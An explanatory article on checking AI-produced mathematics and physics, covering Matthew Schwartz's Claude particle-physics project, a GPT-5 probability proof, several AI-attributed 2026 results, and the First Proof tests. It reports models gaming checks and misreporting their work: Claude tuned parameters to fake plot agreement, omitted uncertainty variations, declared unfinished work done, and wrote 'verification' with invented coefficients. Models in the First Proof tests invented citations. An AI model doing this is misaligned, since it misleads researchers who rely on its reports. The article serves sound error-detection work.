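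Both records are self-reports, on problems that the experts chose partly because they could check the work. Neither record includes a count of correct steps, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate or a likelihood ratio. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, are also out of date. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, Timothy Gowers later got a doctoral-level result in number theory from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in under two hours, without contributing any mathematics himself. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and said that it "solved two open problems in the physics of black holes" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The errors below are therefore examples of what to look for, and newer models may make them less often.

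### A particle physics calculation with Claude

In December 2025 the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had Claude do a calculation that he was confident he could do himself. His rules, described in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), were to give Claude only text prompts, edit no files and paste in none of his own calculations. Every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt, so he had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, which Claude then worked through. The project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI.

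The calculation concerns collisions between electrons and positrons, which produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of a collision with a number that ranges from 0 for two opposite jets to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. For three massless particles it is at most 3/4, when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120°, so a higher value requires a fourth particle. The simplest approximation includes only three particles and therefore drops abruptly to zero at 3/4, and the next correction grows without limit just above that point. Claude's task was to add up the largest corrections of every order, which turns the jump into a smooth curve.

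Claude ran a simulation, derived formulas and, after a few tries, got excellent agreement between the two. After three days it had a 20-page draft. When Schwartz read the work closely, he questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude admitted that it "was just masking the problem". Further questions revealed that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors behind the mismatch. The final agreement was neat, but a correct calculation would have matched too, so the agreement alone didn't show that anything was wrong. The ln 3 term was a more useful clue, though it took an expert to recognize it as odd.

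A later plot had the same problem. Such a calculation contains several energy scales that the physicist can choose within limits: one for the initial collision, one for the jets and one for low-energy radiation. Physicists vary each scale and draw the spread of results as an uncertainty band. Claude decided that the variations of the collision scale were too large and left them out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz calls the resulting plots "too good" but does not name a single check that exposed them. The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the faked one, so the plot's appearance was almost no evidence either way, and a reader would have had to ask which variations the band included.

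### The formula that looked natural

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which every later result depended. The formula builds the prediction from separate functions for the initial collision, each of the three jets and the soft radiation. Claude had copied part of it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula "looked good and was natural", and he then spent hours confirming the error. Claude fixed it after a single prompt, in which Schwartz said that the part for the jets was wrong and had to be derived from first principles.

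Claude's draft of 22 December is online as Schwartz (2025), *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder*. In that draft, when one jet splits into two nearby particles, the change in C depends only on the jet's mass m and the total energy Q:

$$C=\frac34+\frac83\,\frac{m^2}{Q^2}.$$

The published paper, Schwartz (2026), *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, has instead

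$$C=\frac34+\frac92\,\frac{m^2}{Q^2}\sin^2\phi,$$

where φ is the angle between the direction in which the jet splits and the plane of the three jets. A split within the plane has no effect.

In hindsight, two of the four signs were visible. One was vagueness at a key step. Claude wrote that it had put the jet masses into the formula for three massless particles, expanded, and found 8/3, but it did not show the expansion. The substitution it described gives 27/4, because near the symmetric collision a small increase δ in one of the formula's three inputs raises C by 27δ/8, and each jet's mass enters two of the inputs. The number 8/3 occurs in earlier work on this problem as a factor for rescaling the distance from 3/4. A reader might not notice that the expansion was missing, because it looked like routine algebra.

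The other sign was an inconsistency within the draft. A few paragraphs after the jet formula, Claude correctly derived that a soft particle raises C only if it leaves the plane. The two formulas concern closely related questions, and a reader who compared them would have wondered why the plane mattered in only one.

Schwartz also lists smaller errors:

| Error | Sign visible beforehand | What exposed it |
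|---|---|---|
| Claude declared a stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | None of the four | Schwartz compared the work with the plan |
| "Verification" documents contained invented coefficients | Unsupported premise: a "standard" consistency condition | Schwartz challenged the documents |
| A draft misstated how soft radiation changes C | Unsupported premise: a bare assertion | Claude derived the effect from scratch |
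| An oversimplified formula in the code passed a test automatically | Neatness: the test could not fail | Hours of debugging |

Schwartz eventually added a rule against vagueness to Claude's standing instructions. Claude was not to use phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency" to skip a step, and had to show the calculation or say "I don't know".

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught errors in each other's work, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms, and none could resolve a stray log(4π). Agreement among the models was useful evidence but not proof, as Etingof also warns. After many cross-checks, Schwartz states that the final plot is correct.

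### A probability theorem with GPT-5

In August 2025 Ivan Nourdin of the University of Luxembourg, with C.-P. Diez and L. da Maia, gave GPT-5 a problem from his own field. It concerns a random quantity X = Y + Z with mean 0 and variance 1. Y and Z are each built from normally distributed noise, roughly as polynomials of fixed degrees p and q, one odd and one even. If X were normally distributed, the average of $X^4$ would be 3. Other mathematicians had recently proved a converse for sums of this kind. They showed that if the average of $X^4$ approaches 3, the distribution of X approaches the normal distribution, but their theorem did not give the speed of convergence.

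Nourdin and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the speed. They pointed it to the Malliavin–Stein method, which combines a calculus for functions of random noise with a technique for measuring distance from the normal distribution. After about three minutes it answered

$$d(X,N)\le 2\sqrt{C_{p,q}\,\bigl(E[X^4]-3\bigr)}.$$

Here N is a normal variable, E denotes an average and d is the largest difference between an event's probability under X and under N. The constant $C_{p,q}$ depends only on the two degrees.

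The proof contained a wrong formula for the covariance of $Y^2$ and $Z^2$, which measures whether the two squares tend to be large together. When the mathematicians asked GPT-5 to check the formula, it said the formula was correct and offered a derivation "from first principles". The derivation relied on an identity that is false in general. GPT-5 conceded the mistake only when they singled out the identity and asked why it should hold, and it then supplied a counterexample. The correct formula has extra terms that are never negative. The inequality in the proof needed the covariance to be large enough, so both the inequality and the theorem still held.

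GPT-5 justified the false identity only by mentioning "symmetrization". Comparing its first two answers would not have revealed the error, because both gave the same wrong formula. The answers did differ in the constant $C_{p,q}$, where one factor for degrees 3 and 4 was 36 in the first answer and 9 in the second. This difference was harmless because a larger constant only weakens the bound, so both bounds are true.

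The team then asked for a version in which randomly scattered points (a Poisson process) replace the normal noise. GPT-5 correctly noticed that the average of $Y^3Z$ no longer has to vanish. But it also assumed that the covariance of the squares tends to zero, and claimed that nobody could guarantee its sign in this setting. The team asked whether a paper they had supplied contained anything to show that the covariance is always positive, and GPT-5 answered "no". They then pointed to an inequality in that paper, which says that a certain variance is at most a positive constant times

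$$E[F^2G^2]-2E[FG]^2-\mathrm{Var}(F)\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

A variance is never negative, so this expression isn't either. When F and G have mean zero, the first and last terms together are the covariance of $F^2$ and $G^2$. This covariance is therefore at least $2E[FG]^2$, and so never negative. GPT-5 reached this conclusion as soon as it had the equation number. Its original theorem was true but weaker than necessary. The warning sign was again an unsupported premise, this time a claim that a result was unavailable, which could be checked by searching the supplied paper for the covariance.

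The team judged that GPT-5 had mostly carried out their instructions, but that checking and steering it took up any time it saved. In *The future of mathematics in the age of AI* (June 2026), Nourdin repeated the verdict that the August 2025 experiment was "overall mixed" and much like working with a junior assistant. By then, a journal had accepted the team's paper.

### Units, limiting cases and recomputation

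Claude did not know which checks to run on its own results. Schwartz had to name each standard check, which Claude then ran in about five minutes, and each one revealed bugs. Three general checks need little specialist knowledge and would have caught several of the errors above.

The quickest check is to compare units and scaling. Both sides of an equation must have the same units and must change by the same factor when an input is rescaled. A referee used such a scaling check on a machine proof in the second First Proof test. The 7 January 2026 version of Schwartz's published paper defines a squared mass as a sum of squared momenta divided by momenta. In the units physicists use here, the left side is a momentum squared, but the right side is a momentum. This is probably a notation error, because if each denominator is a particle's fraction of the jet's momentum, the units match and the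 definition reproduces the correct formula.

But this test doesn't reveal the two main errors, because a formula can have the right units and scaling and still contain a wrong number or be missing an angle. The ratio $m^2/Q^2$ in Claude's December formula has no units, as it should. Doubling Y multiplies both sides of GPT-5's covariance formula by four.

Both errors show up in limiting cases. For the covariance, let Y and Z be the same standard normal variable, which has degree 1. The covariance of $Y^2$ with itself is $E[Y^4]-E[Y^2]^2=3-1=2$, but GPT-5's formula gives 1.

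For the jets, suppose that all the particles lie in one plane. The definition of C uses three numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions:

$$C=3(\lambda_1\lambda_2+\lambda_2\lambda_3+\lambda_3\lambda_1).$$

In a flat collision $\lambda_3=0$, so $C=3\lambda_1(1-\lambda_1)$, which is at most 3/4 for any number of particles. The December formula puts C above 3/4 whenever a jet splits, even if the split stays within the plane, so it must be wrong. The January paper also gives a formula for C as a sum over pairs of particles. For the symmetric three-particle collision, this formula gives 3/8 instead of 3/4 because it is missing a factor of 2, although the paper uses the right factor later.

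The third check is to recompute a result independently, with numbers. Take two particles of energy 1, each 10° from a common axis, and two more of energy 1.97, each 120° from the axis on opposite sides. The first pair plays the part of a jet that has split. A few lines of code give C from its definition:

| Direction of the split | C from the definition | December formula | January formula |
|---|---|---|---|
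| Within the plane | 0.7498 | 0.7591 | 0.7500 |
| At right angles to the plane | 0.7650 | 0.7591 | 0.7654 |

The January formula is an approximation for narrow splits, so its small deviations are expected. The December formula fails in both rows. In the December draft, Claude reported a numerical test for its correct soft-particle formula but none for its jet formula. The January formula also needed a numerical test, because its printed derivation attributes the effect to the part of the split within the plane, and that part has no effect.

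Recomputation helps only if the second calculation could have come out differently. The December draft includes a direct calculation of a quantity that describes soft radiation. The result, $12C_F+2\beta_0$, matched the value that the rest of the theory seemed to require, and Claude presented this match as a "nontrivial check" of the factorization formula. The January paper gives $2(2C_F+C_A)\ln 3$ instead. $C_F$, $C_A$ and $\beta_0$ are constants of the strong nuclear force. The two papers may define the quantity slightly differently, but the January result has no $\beta_0$ term, and the formula that the check had supported was wrong.

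A smaller error in the same draft involves only fractions. To show that three particles reach at most 3/4, Claude multiplied $6\times\frac13\times\frac13\times\frac13$ to get $\frac29$, then wrote $\frac29\times3=\frac34$, although the product is $\frac23$. The maximum is 3/4, but the correct calculation divides $\frac29$ by $\left(\frac23\right)^3$, a factor that Claude had left out. A reader who already knows the answer can easily miss this kind of error, so it is safer to cover the right-hand side and work out the left.

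## Surprisingly neat results that were correct

Several of the most important results of 2026 were neat enough to arouse suspicion, but they were correct. A three-line formula refuted a conjecture from 1939, and a five-page paper settled a problem that had been open for more than half a century. A constant known only to lie between 2 and about 2.371 turned out to be exactly 9/4. These results are famous because they are correct, so they can't show how often neat results are wrong. They are still useful examples because each needed a different kind of check.

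### A counterexample that takes minutes to verify

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers in which each output is a polynomial in the inputs. At every point, the map's partial derivatives form a square matrix whose determinant, called the Jacobian, is nonzero exactly when the map has an inverse near that point. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is a nonzero constant, then a single polynomial map inverts the original everywhere.

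With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative has the form ax + b. Functions that aren't polynomials can repeat values even if their derivative is never zero. For example, $e^x$ equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi, so no function can recover x from $e^x$. The conjecture was that polynomials never repeat values in this way.

By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample with three variables, which also refutes the conjecture for any larger number. The two-variable case remains open. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. Its three outputs are

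$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

Two calculations prove that it works. The first is to expand the Jacobian, which comes to −2 at every point. The second is to substitute three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all of which the map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that one point back to three places, so there is no inverse. The substitutions need only fractions. At the second point, for example, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first output is

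$$-\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14.$$

The constant Jacobian looks too good to be true. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian could have degree 18 and contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, but all of them cancel. A general map of this degree in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three outputs. Tao writes that the construction, presented this way, "appears like a massive miracle", and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Other mathematicians later explained the example geometrically, and Tao reworked their explanation to leave fewer coincidences, though a few remain. The refutation doesn't depend on an explanation, because the two calculations are enough to prove it.

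The calculations could also have failed. For example, changing the 4 in the first output to a 5 adds 12xy and some higher-degree terms to the Jacobian, so it is no longer constant. Claude's "verification" in Schwartz's project was different because one of its tests passed automatically.

A *certificate* is an object that comes with a short and complete check. The product 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is not prime, because one multiplication confirms it. The claim that 8,053 is prime is just as short, but confirming it by trial division takes 24 divisions.

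### A five-page paper on invariant subspaces

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish blog post, introduces the second problem with the finite-dimensional case. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the transformation only multiplies by a number. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the transformation maps it into itself. For example, a quarter turn of the plane, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), leaves no real line in place, but it multiplies the complex vector (1, −i) by i.

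A linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space may have no eigenvector. The standard example of such a space is the Hilbert space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The shift that sends $(x_1,x_2,\dots)$ to $(0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ has no eigenvector, but the lists that begin with 0 form an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator, meaning a linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A closed subspace is one that contains its own limit points.

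On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper, signed by Claude, that describes an operator with no such subspace. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

A reader in December 2026 had a good reason to distrust a short paper on this problem. In 2023 Per Enflo claimed to prove the opposite answer in a 13-page preprint with a single reference, as Brownlowe (2023) described in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?*. Enflo's strong record was also a misleading guide. In the 1980s he and Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a wider class where such examples are easier to build.

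Claude's operator T is a counterexample, but unlike the polynomial map, it can't be verified with a finite set of substitutions. For any nonzero vector v, the linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on, together with their limits, form a closed subspace that T maps into itself. Claude therefore had to prove that, for every nonzero v, these combinations come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. A sceptical reader should start by checking that proof.

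Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof, and the release included a Lean version of 3,753 lines, or about 750 for each page of the paper. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild passed three separate checking programs. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so the auditors also confirmed that this statement concerns Hilbert spaces. A counterexample on some Banach space would have been much less surprising.

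The auditors then deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and Lean correctly rejected the proof. If the subspace need not be closed, every operator has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space, formed by the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on. Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step account of the construction for human readers.

### Matrix multiplication: 9/4 instead of 2

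The third neat result is a value for the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, which reduces the total to about $n^{2.81}$. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries to write down. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

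That expectation was also a neat answer without a derivation. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in 2 and says he doubted it only because he saw no strong argument for it. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, without constructing an algorithm that shows it, and on 24 November it released a 111-page proof that no method does better. The gap matters for large tables. For n = 10,000, $n^{9/4}$ is ten times $n^2$, ignoring constant factors.

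Aaronson was surprised that the true value is a rational number at all. But 9/4 has a visible origin. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, re-proved OpenAI's upper bound with an explicit method. Its basic trick obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick gives every exponent above

$$\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

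For c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261 and for c = 1,000 it is 2.251. Since log(1 + t) is close to t when t is small, the fraction tends to 3/2 as c grows, and the whole expression tends to 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

In October, 9/4 could still have been a limit of the technique instead of the answer. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument can never get below 9/4, but other kinds might have. The November proof shows that no other kind can either. It assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly compress networks that test whether the entries of a list are all different, until the networks are smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. In Maier's account, the number 9/4 comes this time from a geometric picture, a tripod with three equal arms. If both proofs are valid,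 the upper and lower bounds meet at 9/4, so no other value is possible.

The two halves were checked differently. For the upper bound, Pass and two other groups produced their own proofs or extensions, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For the lower bound, the main evidence is a Lean proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the auditors rebuilt the proof's 257,771 lines on 5 December and that two checking programs accepted them. The Lean proof establishes the exponent but doesn't cover a sharper statement in the paper, that at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions are necessary for every $n \geq 2$.

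Aaronson now presumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is a reason to doubt it. This is a judgement about how often such proofs are correct, and there are exceptions. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. They belonged to the same collection as the 9/4 papers, but nobody had formalized them.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

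The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looked the opposite. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly prime numbers can occur. It implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude's help, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

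The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. At the same number of lines per page as Claude's invariant subspace paper, it would fill more than 20,000 pages, far too many for anyone to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both versions. Most of the original length was unnecessary, since the second version proves the same theorem and is more than 200 times shorter.

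Length would have been no help in sorting these works:

| Work | Length | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Read's operator on a Banach space (1985) | 13 pages | Yes |
| Enflo's operator on a Banach space (1987) | 101 pages | Yes |
| Enflo's preprint on Hilbert spaces (2023) | 13 pages | No |
| Claude's operator on a Hilbert space (2026) | 5 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI's lower bound for ω (2026) | 111 pages | Yes |
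| Riemann hypothesis, first version (2026) | 17 million lines | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, second version (2026) | 76,000 lines | Yes |

The table has only one wrong entry because it lists famous results. Long wrong proofs are common too, as the first round of First Proof showed.

### Short certificates and short arguments

Neatness is a concern when the simplicity could come from missing work. Once a certificate passes its check, nothing can be missing, so a reader can ignore how unlikely the object looked. A short argument is harder to judge, because one that rests on a good idea can look the same as one that skips the key step.

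A neat counterexample is less suspicious than a neat general proof. A general theorem covers infinitely many cases, and a proof of it becomes simpler if it overlooks the awkward ones. Flash-Thinking's olympiad solution was simple because it treated only the roots 1, 2, …, n. A counterexample concerns a single object, which can be as special as its finder likes, so round numbers and lucky cancellations are no reason to doubt it, and they make it easier to check.

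The advantage is smaller when the claim about that single object is itself general. A reader can check the polynomial map by confirming one identity and three substitutions, but the claim about Claude's operator covers every nonzero vector in an infinite-dimensional space. A flawed five-page argument that covered only convenient vectors would have looked much like the correct one. Before trusting a neat counterexample, it helps to ask which properties it must have and whether a finite calculation can check them.

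The distinction between certificates and short arguments matters more for language models than for human authors, because a model can produce thousands of attempts and its user may see only the best one. This selection is harmless for certificates, because a map that passes the Jacobian test is a valid counterexample even if a million others failed. But if someone picks the most convincing of a thousand short, wrong proofs, they are likely to pick the one whose gap is hardest to see.

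## A false premise presented as a fundamental result: the first First Proof test

An unsupported premise, the fourth warning sign, can lead valid steps to a false conclusion. The first First Proof test, in February 2026, provides an unusually good record of how this happens. Mathematicians gave language models ten questions from their own unpublished research, and whoever wrote each question then recorded where the answers went wrong.

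### Ten questions and their authors' comments

For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) chose questions that had come up in their work and that they had already answered in about five pages or less. They tried roughly 20 candidates on earlier models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. They published the final ten on 5 February and kept their answers encrypted until 13 February so that anyone could try the questions in the meantime.

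For its own test, the team used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think with two prompts. Both prompts required an answer that met the "standards of rigor and scholarship that prevail in the mathematical literature". In one, the team also told the model not to search the web. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models wrote confident proofs for every question, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct.

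| Question and author | What the author found in the models' answers |
|---|---|
| 1, Martin Hairer | A false premise; in another answer, an unpublished sketch cited as a detailed proof |
| 2, Paul Nelson | A "standard" result that never holds |
| 3, Lauren Williams | A trivial solution that the question had ruled out, or an answer to a different question |
| 4, Nikhil Srivastava | A wrong formula, then an ending without details |
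| 5, Andrew Blumberg | A mostly correct statement with a sketchy proof; in some runs, invented lemmas |
| 6, Daniel Spielman | A very vague ending from Gemini; ChatGPT admitted that it could not answer |
| 7, Shmuel Weinberger | A false theorem about fixed points |
| 8, Mohammed Abouzaid | Local constructions that do not fit together |
| 9, Joe Kileel | An essentially correct best answer; some other answers were wrong |
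| 10, Tamara Kolda | A correct answer, faster than Kolda's own, without adequate citations |

Outside entrants did better, and the two leading companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each apparently solved about half of the questions. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives OpenAI's assessment of its own proofs, and *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports experts' opinions of the proofs by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia. Entrants had varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The first test had no formal grading scheme, but *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) includes referees' reports on a second set of ten questions.

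OpenAI first believed that its proof for Question 2 was probably correct, but withdrew that judgement after reading the authors' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians.

### When two probability measures are equivalent

Hairer's question depends on comparing probability measures, which assign a probability to every event. Two measures are *equivalent* if they agree on which events have probability zero. They are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. In that case, a single sample is in principle enough to tell which measure it came from.

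A normal variable with mean 0 and one with mean 1 have equivalent distributions. The two can give an event different probabilities, but any event with probability zero under one also has probability zero under the other.

With infinitely many variables, whether the two distributions are equivalent depends on the shift. Adding 1 to every term of an infinite sequence of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 changes the limit of the average of the first n terms from 0 to 1, so the original and shifted distributions are mutually singular. But if the shift adds 1 to the first term, 1/2 to the second, 1/4 to the third and so on, the distributions are equivalent. In general, they are equivalent exactly when the squares of the added numbers have a finite sum, which is a case of the Cameron–Martin theorem.

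### Hairer's question and the false premise

Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, asked about the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, which comes from quantum field theory and describes a random field on a three-dimensional torus (a box with opposite faces joined). The simplest such field is the Gaussian free field, an infinite-dimensional relative of the normal distribution. The $\Phi^4_3$ measure formally reweights the free field, using its fourth power, to make large values less likely. The field is too rough to have a fourth power in the ordinary sense, so mathematicians first subtract quantities that become infinite, a procedure called renormalisation.

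The question was whether the field's distribution before adding a smooth function ψ, not identically zero, is equivalent to its distribution afterward. The correct answer is no, because the two distributions are mutually singular for every such ψ.

Hairer reports that a model started from the claim that the $\Phi^4_3$ measure is equivalent to the free field, and then correctly deduced the wrong answer. Write μ for the $\Phi^4_3$ measure, ν for the free field, and $\mu_\psi$ and $\nu_\psi$ for the shifted versions. The deduction needs only a few lines:

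1. μ is equivalent to ν. (This is the premise.)
2. ν is equivalent to $\nu_\psi$, by the Cameron–Martin theorem, because ψ is smooth.
3. $\nu_\psi$ is equivalent to $\mu_\psi$, by shifting both measures in line 1.
4. Therefore μ is equivalent to $\mu_\psi$.

Lines 2 to 4 are valid, but line 1 is false in three dimensions. It is true in two dimensions, where the four lines are a correct proof. *Singularity of Solutions to Singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024) states both facts about line 1 and gives references for each.

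A reader who knows no field theory could still have become suspicious of the premise in line 1. The question specifies three dimensions, but nothing after line 1 depends on the dimension, so the dimension has to matter in the premise. Tao's "conservation of difficulty" also applies, because the argument relies almost entirely on the premise. If the premise were a standard fact, the answer would follow in three lines, and a specialist would hardly have needed five pages.

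Looking up the premise would also have exposed it as false. In the abstract of *The $Φ^4_3$ measure via Girsanov's theorem*, Barashkov and Gubinelli (2020) promise a self-contained proof that the measure is singular with respect to the free field. They also describe the measure as an "absolutely continuous perturbation of a random shift" of the free field. A careless reader who missed the words "random shift" could conclude that the measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the free field, which is half of the false premise that the two are equivalent.

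### Why the false premise does not settle the question

Refuting the premise invalidates the model's proof but leaves Hairer's question open. For example, the law of a sequence of independent normal variables with variance 2 is singular with respect to the law with variance 1, since the average of the squares tends to 2 instead of 1. Yet the shifts that turn each law into an equivalent one are exactly the same. Hairer explains that, in a suitable sense, the $\Phi^4$ measure stops being equivalent to the free field at dimension 8/3, but the borderline for equivalence under shifts is dimension 3. The model's conclusion is therefore true between these dimensions, even though its premise is false there.

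Hairer's proof, written with Jacopo Peroni, therefore constructs an event that separates the original measure from the shifted one. Let $u_N$ be the field with all frequencies above N removed, and consider

$$u_N^3-3a_Nu_N+9b_Nu_N.$$

The constants $a_N$ and $b_N$ grow without limit, and $b_N$ grows at least as fast as $\log N$. If we multiply the expression by ψ, integrate over the torus, and divide by, say, $(\log N)^{3/4}$, then for a field drawn from μ the result tends to 0 as N runs through the powers of 2.

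Adding ψ to the field adds $9b_N\psi_N$ to the expression, along with terms that vanish after the division. The new term contributes about $9b_N\int\psi^2$ to the integral. After the division, this contribution still grows at least as fast as $(\log N)^{1/4}$, so the event "the result tends to 0" has probability 1 before the shift and 0 after it.

A simulation would have helped little because the growth is so slow. Raising N from 10 to 10 billion multiplies log N by only ten.

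In another attempt, ChatGPT found a note on Hairer's website and quoted its result, which is correct. It said the note contained a detailed proof, but the note has only a very short sketch, far below the standard of a published article. A reader could have confirmed that the note exists by searching for it, but would have had to open it to notice the problem.

### A "standard" result that never holds

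Nelson's question concerns integrals over groups of matrices with entries in number systems such as the p-adic numbers. The task was to find a single function W such that, for every representation π in a certain family, some function V makes an integral involving W and V finite and nonzero. In some of the models' attempts, W depended on π, which makes the problem much easier, and the change was not always stated.

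ChatGPT's best attempt began well. It chose a suitable W and, as in Nelson's solution, reduced the problem to finding a V for which a simpler integral is nonzero. This was the key step. ChatGPT then tried to choose V so that the integrand is constant wherever it isn't zero, which would make the integral obviously nonzero.

The plan fails even for 1-by-1 matrices, where the integral is a type of Gauss sum. A small Gauss sum shows the difficulty:

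$$e^{2\pi i/5}-e^{4\pi i/5}-e^{6\pi i/5}+e^{8\pi i/5}=\sqrt5.$$

The four terms all have size 1 but point in different directions, so they partly cancel. The total is still nonzero, but proving that takes an argument about the whole sum. If the terms were equal, the total would have size 4.

ChatGPT obtained its V by appealing to a "standard Howe-vector existence result", according to which V vanishes outside a certain region. Nelson points out that this never happens. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number multiplies the value of V by a nonzero factor, so if V is nonzero at one matrix, it is nonzero at all these multiples, including some outside the region. Nelson found the error by looking for the first place where ChatGPT claimed more about where V vanishes than is true in general.

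Some answers to Blumberg's question, in algebraic topology, also cited invented sources. The best answers contained an essentially correct definition and theorem, and their proofs followed the outline of a real earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall. But several runs cited a famous paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel for lemmas it does not contain, and one run invented an entire paper and attributed the result to it. A reader can expose these citations by looking for the lemma or the paper. The Howe-vector claim is harder to check this way because it has a technical name but no precise statement to look up, so a reader has to test the mathematics.

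### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, used the authors' comments to define four types of failure:

- **Citation fabrication:** the model invents a source, as in Question 5.
- **Premise smuggling:** the model relies on an unsupported premise, as in Question 1.
- **Silent reformulation:** the model solves an easier problem and presents it as the original, as in Question 3.
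- **Local-to-global gap:** each local step works, but the model never checks that the pieces fit together, as in Question 8.

They then gave Questions 1, 2 and 5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the First Proof team's test. A quota error stopped one run, and the others produced eight proofs, none of which reached a correct answer.

Their search for unsupported premises had two stages. First, a program flagged every sentence with a phrase such as "fundamental result", "well-known", "it is known" or "clearly". Then a second model read each flagged sentence with some of the surrounding text, and confirmed the flag only if the sentence made a nontrivial claim that the argument depended on and that text contained neither a proof nor a citation for it. Before the search, one of the researchers had read all eight proofs and found an unsupported premise in each.

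| Proof | Unsupported premise | Did the search catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run 1 | The $\Phi^4_3$ measure is equivalent to the free field | Yes |
| Question 1, run 2 | Averages of the field's renormalised cube are finite | Yes |
| Question 1, run 3 | A formula for shifted powers still holds in the limit | No |
| Question 2, run 1 | A theorem about one integral also covers Nelson's modified integral | No |
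| Question 2, run 2 | Facts about a related function rule out a finite integral | Yes |
| Question 5, runs 1 and 3 | Classical results carry over to Blumberg's setting | No |
| Question 5, run 2 | Two claims, one justified by a "standard argument" | Yes, both |

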